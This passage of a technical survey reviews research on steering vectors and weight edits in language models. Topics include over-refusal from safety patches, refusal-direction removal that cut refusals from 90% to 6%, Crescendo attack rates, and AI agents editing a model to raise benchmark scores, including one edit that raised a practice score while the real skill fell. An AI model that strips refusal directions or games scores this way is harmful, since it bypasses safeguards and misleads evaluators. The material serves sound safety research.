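| Models | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5 (3B to 32B) | Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Strength | The same multiples for every vector | Usually set for each vector, within the range where text stays fluent |

Both teams used Qwen2.5-7B and got different results, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. On that model, Li and colleagues found that similarity to refusal explained 85% of the variance, while Ong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11. The two teams did steer it at different layers, 19 and 13.

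The most important difference seems to be the outcome each study measured. Only one of Ong and colleagues' six sets of prompts contained borderline-harmful requests. A model has little reason to refuse the others, such as a request to fix some code, with or without steering, so averaging over all six sets would dilute any effect. Ong and colleagues note that their prompts do not test resistance to attacks. An attack may bring a model close to complying, so that a small push along r changes whether it refuses. The choice of vectors could also matter. If few of the 46 to 51 behaviours overlap much with refusal, other influences would hide the relationship that Li and colleagues saw in their two groups.

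An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B could settle most of this disagreement. It would apply both sets of vectors at the same layer and strengths, compare them with both versions of the refusal direction, and measure both outcomes. If similarity to r predicted attack success for Ong and colleagues' vectors too, the disagreement would come from which outcome each team measured or how it defined refusal. If it did so only for the nine traits, Li and colleagues' result would not extend to steering in general.

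Neither study supports using a vector's low similarity to refusal as a safety check. Ong and colleagues found that it predicted nothing useful, and in Li and colleagues' data, vectors kept at least three quarters of their average effect after the refusal part was removed.

### Where the other side effects appear

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at a wider set of outcomes. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The targets were refusal, bias and *hallucination* (making things up), and 18 datasets covered these and other behaviours. Their measure of side effects was

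√(average of (score after − score before)²)

over all the datasets that the vector was not aimed at. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means that improvements count as side effects.

By this measure, reasoning changed by less than two points on average. The largest side effects were on moral and political judgement and on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation. These effects exceeded ten points on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about five on the other two models. In the worst case, performance on a social behaviour fell by 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another, so side effects measured on one model are a poor guide to those on another. Developers who test a steered model mainly on reasoning and knowledge would be checking the areas that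 steering damages least.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit the side effects. The first rejected any setting that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The second, *conditional steering*, adds the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. On refusal and hallucination, this kept most of the intended effect with fewer side effects than unfiltered steering. It did worse on bias because the test questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the method added the vector when it should not have. When conditionally steered against one type of hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B still answered more harmful requests and gave more biased answers.

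### Whether steering works on new prompts

A steering vector can also fail to have its intended effect when the prompts change. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The vectors often worked on average, but their effects varied between individual questions. He cites Tan and colleagues, who found that steering could have no effect on some examples or the opposite of the intended effect, and that vectors transferred poorly to reworded prompts.

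Braun found that an engineer can partly predict this from the contrasting pairs. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, the steering vector, is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.6 with it, so the vector describes them much less well. Behaviours were easier to steer reliably when their pairs agreed more closely and when the two kinds of example lay further apart along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

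Success on a few cases is therefore weak evidence. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning practitioners a tool for strengthening or weakening features in an image model and asked them to correct the model's mistakes in two tasks. All eight succeeded on both. One completed the first task after four attempts without working out what was wrong. Three participants warned that a change might affect other features, and three warned that fixing single images would not show that the fix generalised.

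Even when the intended effect carries over, the side effects may grow. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B to bring particular concepts into its answers. They chose each method's steering strength on English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the average changes on scales from 0 to 2, first for English and then for the other languages. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts the strength from token to token.

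| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, no steering | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

The average-difference vector, built as described above, worked equally well in the new languages but did more than twice as much damage, which a Korean test of the target trait alone would not have detected. Relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell more for nine.

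Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on this model and the larger Gemma-2-9B, and combined 11 measures of side effects into one score. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, though some weak vectors slightly improved other abilities. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. With A-PSR, the model expressed the concepts more strongly than with the prompt, so steering may still be worth the side effects when prompting is not strong enough.

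## Internal fixes meant to make a model safer

Steering a model towards JSON output can accidentally weaken its refusals. Other patches are meant to make models safer, for example by reducing bias or toxic language, or by making refusals more reliable. These patches often cause *over-refusal*, in which the model declines harmless requests. Over-refusal is a regression if the original model would have answered. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't detect it, so some benchmarks use harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

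### Steering against social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early quantitative test. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political views from the millions it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and steered with each one at strengths from −20 to 20.

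At settings between −5 and 5, none of the 29 features changed scores much on MMLU or PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. Outside that range, the scores dropped sharply, and some settings made the model unusable.

Even within the safe range, steering changed biases it was not aimed at. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The feature was labeled by the kind of text that activates it, which doesn't determine what strengthening it does. An anti-abortion feature changed the model's choices on immigration questions by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

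The most promising feature was "multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, it cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Both ability tests were multiple-choice knowledge exams, so they could not have detected worse writing or more refusals of harmless requests. With only ten sampled answers per question, the scores were also too noisy to show small losses.

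### Strengthening refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Their autoencoder had 24,576 features and described each activation using 32 of them:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active the feature is, and e is whatever the features leave out. The researchers *clamped* one feature, which means they fixed its activity at a constant c for every token:

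h′ = h + (c − aⱼ)dⱼ

To find the feature, the researchers asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active while it refused. They tried candidates on 250 other prompts and kept the one that raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently. The table compares two clamping strengths with a written instruction to consider safety. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

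| | Original | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
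| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

On WildGuard, clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35.

The losses in knowledge and mathematics seem to come from forcing a single feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to these tests. On MMLU, the model had started choosing option C far more often than the other options. When they clamped an unrelated feature, one for Western philosophy, some scores fell even further. In one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B also raised the refusal rate for harmful requests, from 59.8% to 80.0%, and reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

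Some later methods reduce a model's abilities less. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports safety interventions that barely changed MMLU and GSM8K scores but raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Some of them also lowered scores on programming and on calling software tools, which a developer who ran only MMLU and GSM8K would have missed.

Steering only the start of an answer may also reduce side effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), this kept most of the effect on harmful requests and preserved general ability better than steering throughout. In one example, the researchers steered OLMo 3 7B only at the last token of the prompt. The model began with "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering.

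### Steering during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors* in 2025, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Software builds them automatically from a written description of the trait. A developer can subtract the vector at run time to suppress the trait. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it the trait, then removes the vector afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model does not need to shift in that direction to fit the data. For example, if fitting the data takes a shift of three units towards sycophancy and the vector supplies two, training supplies only one, so the finished model keeps a shift of one unit instead of three.

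Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, note that earlier evidence for the method came from tests of ability, such as MMLU, not refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination, applying the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for hallucination. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that got a harmful answer.

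| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Most of the drop in attack success happened at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. The vector therefore changed refusal more than the trait it was meant to prevent. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength increased, so they did not reveal the change in refusal.

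Tang and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so the models with lower attack rates may also have started to refuse harmless ones. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal, since models trained on the sycophancy data without steering had attack rates of only 8%, 20% and 48%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from preventing this damage.

The safety tests gave conflicting results for the sycophancy patch, so a developer who ran only one of them could have judged the patch neutral, helpful or harmful. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate was 48% at both strength 0 and strength 3. Over the same range, the StrongREJECT score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with the harmful requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

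Run-time steering suppressed the traits more completely, bringing trait scores below 6% on every model. The text stayed coherent, except on Llama with the hallucination vector at full strength, where coherence fell to 40%. But Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering to the original models, which showed the traits far less to begin with (4% to 34%, against 89% to 100% after fine-tuning). They did not test refusal under run-time steering, so their experiment can't show which approach is safer.

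Steering can also be used to repair a model after bad training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data made Llama-3.3-70B misbehave more broadly, raising its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two methods of steering it towards honesty raised its honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. The steered model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time, respectively, which the honesty test alone would have missed.

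How long preventative steering protects a model is unclear, as no published study seems to have trained such a model further and checked whether the trait came back. The closest evidence comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They wrote a steering effect permanently into five models' weights. If d is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

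W′ = W − ddᵀW,

which removes the part of W's output that points along d. (On two of the models they removed only a share of it.) The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions, of which only about 0.1% were examples of refusal, and the rate returned to 61%. Yet across their experiments, further training reversed on average only 0.4% of the edit. The models had found another way to refuse, so checking that an edit is still in the weights can't show that it still works.

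Glass and colleagues removed a safety behaviour, and later training partly restored it. After a different kind of training, on other data, the refusal rate stayed at 7%, so the durability of a change depends on what the later training rewards. A patch might likewise suppress a fault that then returns if later data encourage it, but Glass and colleagues did not test that.

### Limiting activations that leave a normal range

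Most of the fixes above push every activation in the same direction, including those that need no correction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried a conditional fix in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. The *assistant axis* is the direction from the average character to the model's ordinary assistant persona.

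In simulated conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, the models' activations drifted away from the assistant end of this axis. Models that had drifted further were more likely to answer harmful requests. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, *activation capping*, sets a minimum τ for the position along the axis v:

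h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the minimum τ is 5. Capping leaves an activation of (7, 2) unchanged, because its component along v is already above 5, and moves (3, 2) to (5, 2). Ordinary steering that always added 2 along v would also move (3, 2) to (5, 2), but it would push (7, 2) to (9, 2) even though that activation needed no correction. Capping can therefore do less damage, because it changes only the activations below the minimum and moves them no further than the minimum.

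How often the cap takes effect depends on its threshold. The best-performing threshold was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably changes many of those too, though mostly by small amounts.

Applying the cap to 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to 1,100 role-play attacks by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same attacks and tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed several troubling conversations with the cap in place. In the one with the distressed user, Llama now recognised the signs of distress and encouraged contact with other people.

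None of the four tests measured over-refusal or would have shown damage to creative writing. Such damage is plausible because requests for a particular literary voice also moved the models away from the assistant end, and the cap would push them back.

The normal range also varies between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary activations fall below the English minimum, the cap would act on normal answers and lose much of the advantage of acting only on abnormal activations.

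### Editing only the parts that seem responsible

Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the model. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to try to reduce toxic language in two GPT-2 models and one GPT-Neo model, with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters.

1. IRepair takes a batch of toxic text and calculates how sensitive the model's probability of producing it is to the weights in each layer.
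2. It selects the most sensitive layer.
3. It trains only that layer, on non-toxic continuations of the same prompts.

An optional penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The table gives averages over the three models. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and *perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better for both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard training method that can change every layer.

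| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| Most sensitive layer, chosen once | 40.9 | 18.0 |
| Least sensitive layer at each step | 41.1 | 19.2 |

IRepair removed more toxicity than DPO and damaged prediction less, but it had to keep reselecting which layer to train. Without the penalty, training only the layer that looked most responsible for toxicity at the start worked barely better than training the least responsible layer at each step. With the penalty, a single fixed layer was enough in the larger GPT-2 model, where toxicity was more concentrated, but not in the other two models. Although each step changes only a small part of the model, the finished repair can extend across much of it.

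Imtiaz and colleagues measured only toxicity and perplexity. Perplexity averages over a lot of text, so it could miss the loss of a specific ability, such as arithmetic, or a new tendency to avoid subjects that often appear in toxic text. The models were also older and not trained as assistants, so the results are weak evidence about over-refusal.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, edited much smaller parts. They compared ways of selecting neurons in five models, then used the selections to strengthen refusal in four. They treated each row of a weight matrix, which produces one number of the matrix's output, as a neuron. They looked for rows that pushed the model towards complying with harmful requests more than with similar harmless ones, excluded as far as possible those that mattered for ordinary text, and set the selected rows to zero.

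Eswar and colleagues zeroed 2% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B, which raised its refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 82%. The edited model refused only 0.4% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 across the hate and crime edits. Their abstract describes over-refusal as low and fluency as preserved, but other tests in the paper show much larger regressions. After the hate edit, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from about 30% to 78%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 51% to 29%. Some edits to Qwen3-8B made it refuse nearly all of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

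How the researchers chose the edits helps explain the contrast. For each edit, they tried dozens of settings, rejected those that made the model refuse too many matched harmless requests or raised perplexity too far, and kept the one that made it refuse the most harmful requests. The edits did well on the measures used to select them and badly on others, as plausible patches to ordinary programs often do.

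The loss in mathematics does not seem to come from refusal itself. Zeroing 0.5% to 1% of the rows at random lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 43 to 50 points, and edits that made it refuse *less* lowered the score by 21 to 38 points. As with the philosophy feature, this type of intervention did damage regardless of its target. The choice of rows did matter for refusal, since the model refused only 27% of hateful requests when the researchers zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. But two selection methods whose top-ranked rows overlapped by only 3% to 6% both worked, so a successful edit does not identify a single location responsible for refusal.

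### Whether the fixes are worth their cost

The practical case for these fixes is strong when a fault is urgent. O'Brien and colleagues found their refusal feature using a single prompt and did not retrain the model, although they first had to train an autoencoder. IRepair without the penalty took 9 to 34 minutes on one graphics processor. A developer can adjust a run-time fix or switch it off, for instance once a retrained model is ready, but switching it off only helps with a regression if somebody notices it. Weight edits are harder to withdraw, because anyone who has downloaded the edited model can keep using it.

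A written prompt takes even less effort to add and is even easier to reverse. On Phi-3 Mini, the safety prompt blocked more Crescendo attacks than either clamp and barely changed performance on knowledge and mathematics, but it blocked fewer of the harmful requests in WildGuard and caused more over-refusal on XSTest. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, prompts and feature steering had comparable side effects on political questions. An internal fix therefore needs to perform better than both the unpatched model and a good prompt.

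Over-refusal can also outweigh the benefit because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. At the WildGuard rates, clamping Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature to 10 would stop about 32 more harmful requests and refuse about 3,400 more harmless ones. Many of WildGuard's harmless requests are designed to look suspicious, so the number of harmless refusals in practice would probably be lower. But even at a tenth of that rate, the model would refuse about ten more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped.

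O'Brien and colleagues suggest a separate classifier to decide when to steer. If the classifier turned on the clamp for only 5% of harmless requests, the 3,400 extra refusals would fall to about 170. But the clamp would then protect only against harmful requests the classifier recognised, so a well-disguised attack might get through.

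## The edit that raised a small model's mathematics score from 7.9% to 48.1%

Some internal patches are meant to raise a model's score on a test of ability. The most widely discussed example comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post of 2 November 2026 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. They used weight-space programming, the method that Kolpona's developers applied to chip design. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

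Other researchers soon reran the published model and confirmed the gain. Most of it came from fewer answers in which the model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

### How Astra made the edit

Astra could not compute gradients or run a training loop. It had practice problems, a Python session with the weights loaded, and 50 requests to run the model, each of which could cover hundreds of examples. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the attempt lasted 20.3 hours, of which a service outage cost 4.7. Over 158 turns of conversation, Astra ran Python code 80 times.

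The post's summary opens with the claim that Astra can tell what a network does just by looking at its weights. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that this describes only the experiments on very small networks, with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, Astra wrote programs and tested the results. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the prompt also named looping as a possible problem.

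In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, 93.0% of its MATH-500 answers hit the 32,768-token limit, usually because the model was repeating the same few lines. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the repair from Astra's logs.

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went round in circles.
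2. It ran the texts through the model and subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones, as an engineer would to build a steering vector. Scaled to length one, the result is the loop direction u.
3. It edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Astra replaced w, a neuron's fixed output vector, with

w′ = w − α(u · w)u.

4. It tried several values of α and several sets of neurons on practice problems, and kept the combination that scored best.

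If u is (1, 0) and w is (2, 3), then α = 1 changes w to (0, 3), which no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6, Astra's final choice, w becomes (−10, 3), which pushes the model away from looping five times as strongly as the original w pushed towards it. Astra applied this to the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most along u on looping text. Each neuron's vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

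The unedited model scored about 9% on practice problems. Setting α to 1 for every neuron in the two layers raised the score to 33%, and the final edit reached 55%. An edit along a random direction scored only 12.5%, so the direction mattered. Finding the direction took 15 minutes, and choosing the neurons and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding, and this one seems to have come from both.

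| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The IFEval result suggests that the repair was not specific to the practice problems, since IFEval contains no mathematics. Astra's best edit to Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Results on Qwen were also uneven. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that Takehi and colleagues ran one attempt for each budget, and that the attempt with 25 requests reached only 14.1% on MATH-500.

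Wang, Hsu and colleagues argue that the edit is a form of activation steering written into the weights. At every token it adds an amount of u that depends on how active the edited neurons are. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that these neurons write 40% to 56% more along u on looping text than on text that finishes normally. The correction is therefore stronger on looping text, where it is needed, but it still applies to other text.

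### How much of the gain needed an edit

Takehi and colleagues had not compared the edit with simpler ways to stop a loop. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) made that comparison in *Steering Out of the Loop*, using the same token limit. They tried changing the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, which can break a repetition. The original tests used 0.6, although Qwen's documentation recommends 1.0. They also tried switching thinking mode off, and they built a standard steering edit, which has the same form as Astra's but takes its direction from looping and productive stretches of the model's own answers.

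| Change | MATH-500 | Answers finished (MATH-500) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 17.6% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| Textbook steering edit | 27.4% | 28.7% | 45.9% |
| Thinking off | 48.6% | 85.9% | 58.1% |
| Astra's edit | 51.7% | 69.1% | 67.6% |

Switching thinking off recovered 93% of the MATH-500 gain without changing any weights. Qwen ships the model with thinking off, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The 7.9% therefore describes the model in a mode that users have to turn on, at a temperature its makers do not recommend. Even with a limit of 81,920 tokens, the unedited model still scored only 9.6%.

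Yang and colleagues then asked whether the edited model could solve anything that the original could not, and found that the edit mostly made it easier for the model to use abilities it already had. They gave the original model 32 more attempts at each of the 426 MATH-500 problems on which all four of its attempts had hit the limit, under eight settings that change only how it generates text. Of the edited model's 747 correct answers to these problems, 97.7% were on problems that the original solved at least once this way. On the problems outside that set, the original with thinking off solved 21 more than the edited model did when the researchers matched the number of finished attempts.

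A single answer from the edited model was right more often than one under any of the eight settings, by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K when cut-off answers counted as wrong. The edited model's answers on MATH-500 averaged 21,900 tokens, against 8,300 with thinking off. When Yang and colleagues used the same number of tokens to generate several answers with thinking off and took a majority vote, the edited model's lead disappeared on both tests but remained on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

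### Other ways to stop the same loops

To find out how small an edit could be, Syed used ordinary gradient training but changed only the weights with the largest gradients. He trained on the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%. The unedited score is higher than the 7.9% in the section title because the sampling settings differ. Fifty training examples were enough for an edit of 1,398 weights.

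He also trained weights at random positions. Training 1,398 of them brought the score to only 16.3%. Training 139,750, about as many as Astra changed, brought it to 43.4%, roughly as good as with carefully chosen weights. The headline figure for the tiny percentage of weights changed is therefore weak evidence that the edit was precise, because training almost any set of weights that large can stop the loops.

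A version of Syed's edit confined to four columns in the first three layers adds nearly the same vector at every token, because those columns belong to channels whose activations hardly vary. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched that edit's accuracy. Under the original 32,768-token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, while Syed's edits scored at most 46.7%. Syed's edits made the model stop early, whereas Astra's allowed longer reasoning. Adding Syed's largest edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%, with about half as many tokens per answer as Astra's edit alone.

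Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search with a linear program. It looks for the smallest total change that pushes looping tokens at least a distance δ away from the loop direction and moves productive tokens by no more than ε:

minimise Σ|vⱼ|
subject to v · h ≤ −δ for looping tokens and |v · h| ≤ ε for productive ones.

Here h holds the neurons' activations at one token, and v is how much of u each neuron's edit adds. No v met every constraint, so the program penalised violations instead of forbidding them. The second constraint acts as a control test within the calculation, but it protects only text like the productive tokens in the sample. With Astra's direction, the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, and the edit changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra did. With a direction computed from the model's own answers, the score was 47.8%. The textbook edit used a similar direction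 and reached only 27.4%, so the choice of neurons and strengths probably explains much of the difference.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1% with 50 requests, and to 51.4% with 10. Its edits acted at the model's output. They rescaled the last normalisation step, which has the same effect as a higher temperature, and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and the end-of-thinking marker. With the rescaling alone, the model scored 20.9% to 22.1% on MATH-500 and kept nearly all of its gain on IFEval. Claude's edits did not help on Gemma 3 270M either.

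### Whether removing an obstacle is a correct fix

Stopping a model from looping is a real repair even if every step of its calculation was right, just as fixing a program that never stops would be. The edit also worked on new problems and on a different kind of task, where many plausible patches fail.

The edit still falls short of a correct patch, whether the fault is taken to be looping or weak mathematics. About a third of the MATH-500 answers still hit the limit, and the edit did little to improve the weak mathematics, which is the fault Astra's instructions described. Takehi and colleagues similarly concluded that an edit can uncover a skill the model already has but cannot give it a new one. A sixfold rise in score does not distinguish removing an obstacle from adding an ability. An engineer who wanted a model that was better at mathematics would have learned more from the run with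 thinking off.

### Sixteen searches and their held-out scores

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably the method works. They had Astra run 16 searches, each with 50 requests, on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B across seven benchmarks. Astra had access only to development problems during the searches.

Three of the searches aimed to improve the small model's mathematics, and all three edited the same matrix in layer 23. The first changed 1,023 numbers and raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.45 points. The second changed 1,037,572 and raised it by 5.00 points, and the third changed 1,981,083 and raised it by 27.30. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of what the next run will produce.

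The 1,023-number edit also raised the small model's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 3.03 points, on IFEval by 12.18, and on SciBench, which asks for numerical answers to science problems, by 20.10. An edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench raised that score by only 17.11 points. This suggests that the edits reduce an obstacle that limits the model across subjects, rather than teach it a particular subject. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the model scored zero both before and after the mathematics edit.

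On the 9B model, one candidate edit for mathematics gained 29.69 points on the development problems and lost 0.35 points on the held-out MATH-500 problems. The unedited model had scored 54.69% on the development problems, which included questions from a hard competition, but 97.70% on MATH-500, so its held-out score had little room to rise and much more room to fall.

Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates a development score. Suppose a model gets half of all problems right and an engineer tests 20 useless edits on 64 fresh problems each. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of the 20 will look about 12 points better than the original by luck alone.

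Astra discarded the 9B candidate and kept the original weights, as it did in six of the 16 searches. It made those decisions using development results, without seeing the held-out scores. In the 9B search on GPQA, for example, Astra measured an early gain of 6.25 points but found a slight loss when it tested more problems. Being able to submit no edit protected the model, an option that early software repair tools rarely used.

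### Raising the practice score instead of the skill

Testing again on new problems does not help if the practice score measures the wrong thing. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B for six image tasks, such as reading handwriting and solving visual mathematics problems. They ran each task with a lower and a higher limit on requests, and kept the final test sets on a separate machine.

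For mathematics, the model had to answer within 256 tokens, and 67% to 69% of its replies to the practice problems hit that limit. Finished replies were right 67% to 75% of the time, and cut-off replies 4% to 7% of the time. The quickest way to raise the score was to shorten the replies, so Claude built a steering edit that made the model concise. The first version also made the model skip its reasoning, which lowered the practice score from 26.6% to 14.1%. Claude corrected the examples and restricted when the edit acted. The final version from the larger budget gained 4.3 points, with a standard error of 2.5, on practice problems that Claude had set aside as a check.

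| Mathematics edit | Accuracy on the private test | Right answers out of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 61 |
| Smaller budget | 19.9% | 49 |
| Larger budget | 17.1% | 42 |

Hennara and colleagues attribute the fall to the lost reasoning, which harder questions need. The set-aside problems could not reveal this because they came from the same collection as the rest of the practice set, while the private test used a different collection. A held-out test can share the weakness of the tests an editor optimises against. Each result comes from a single evaluation on a small test set. A model edited for Arabic handwriting, a task unrelated to mathematics, gave seven more right answers than the original, which the researchers attribute to noise. The loss of 19 is harder to attribute to noise than the loss of 12.

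The handwriting results have the same weakness in a milder form. An edit for English handwriting reduced word errors by about 40% but hardly changed character errors. It had made the model put a space before each punctuation mark, as the reference transcripts do, but had not improved its reading. For Arabic handwriting, where poor reading was the main problem, Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's top-ranked token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30.

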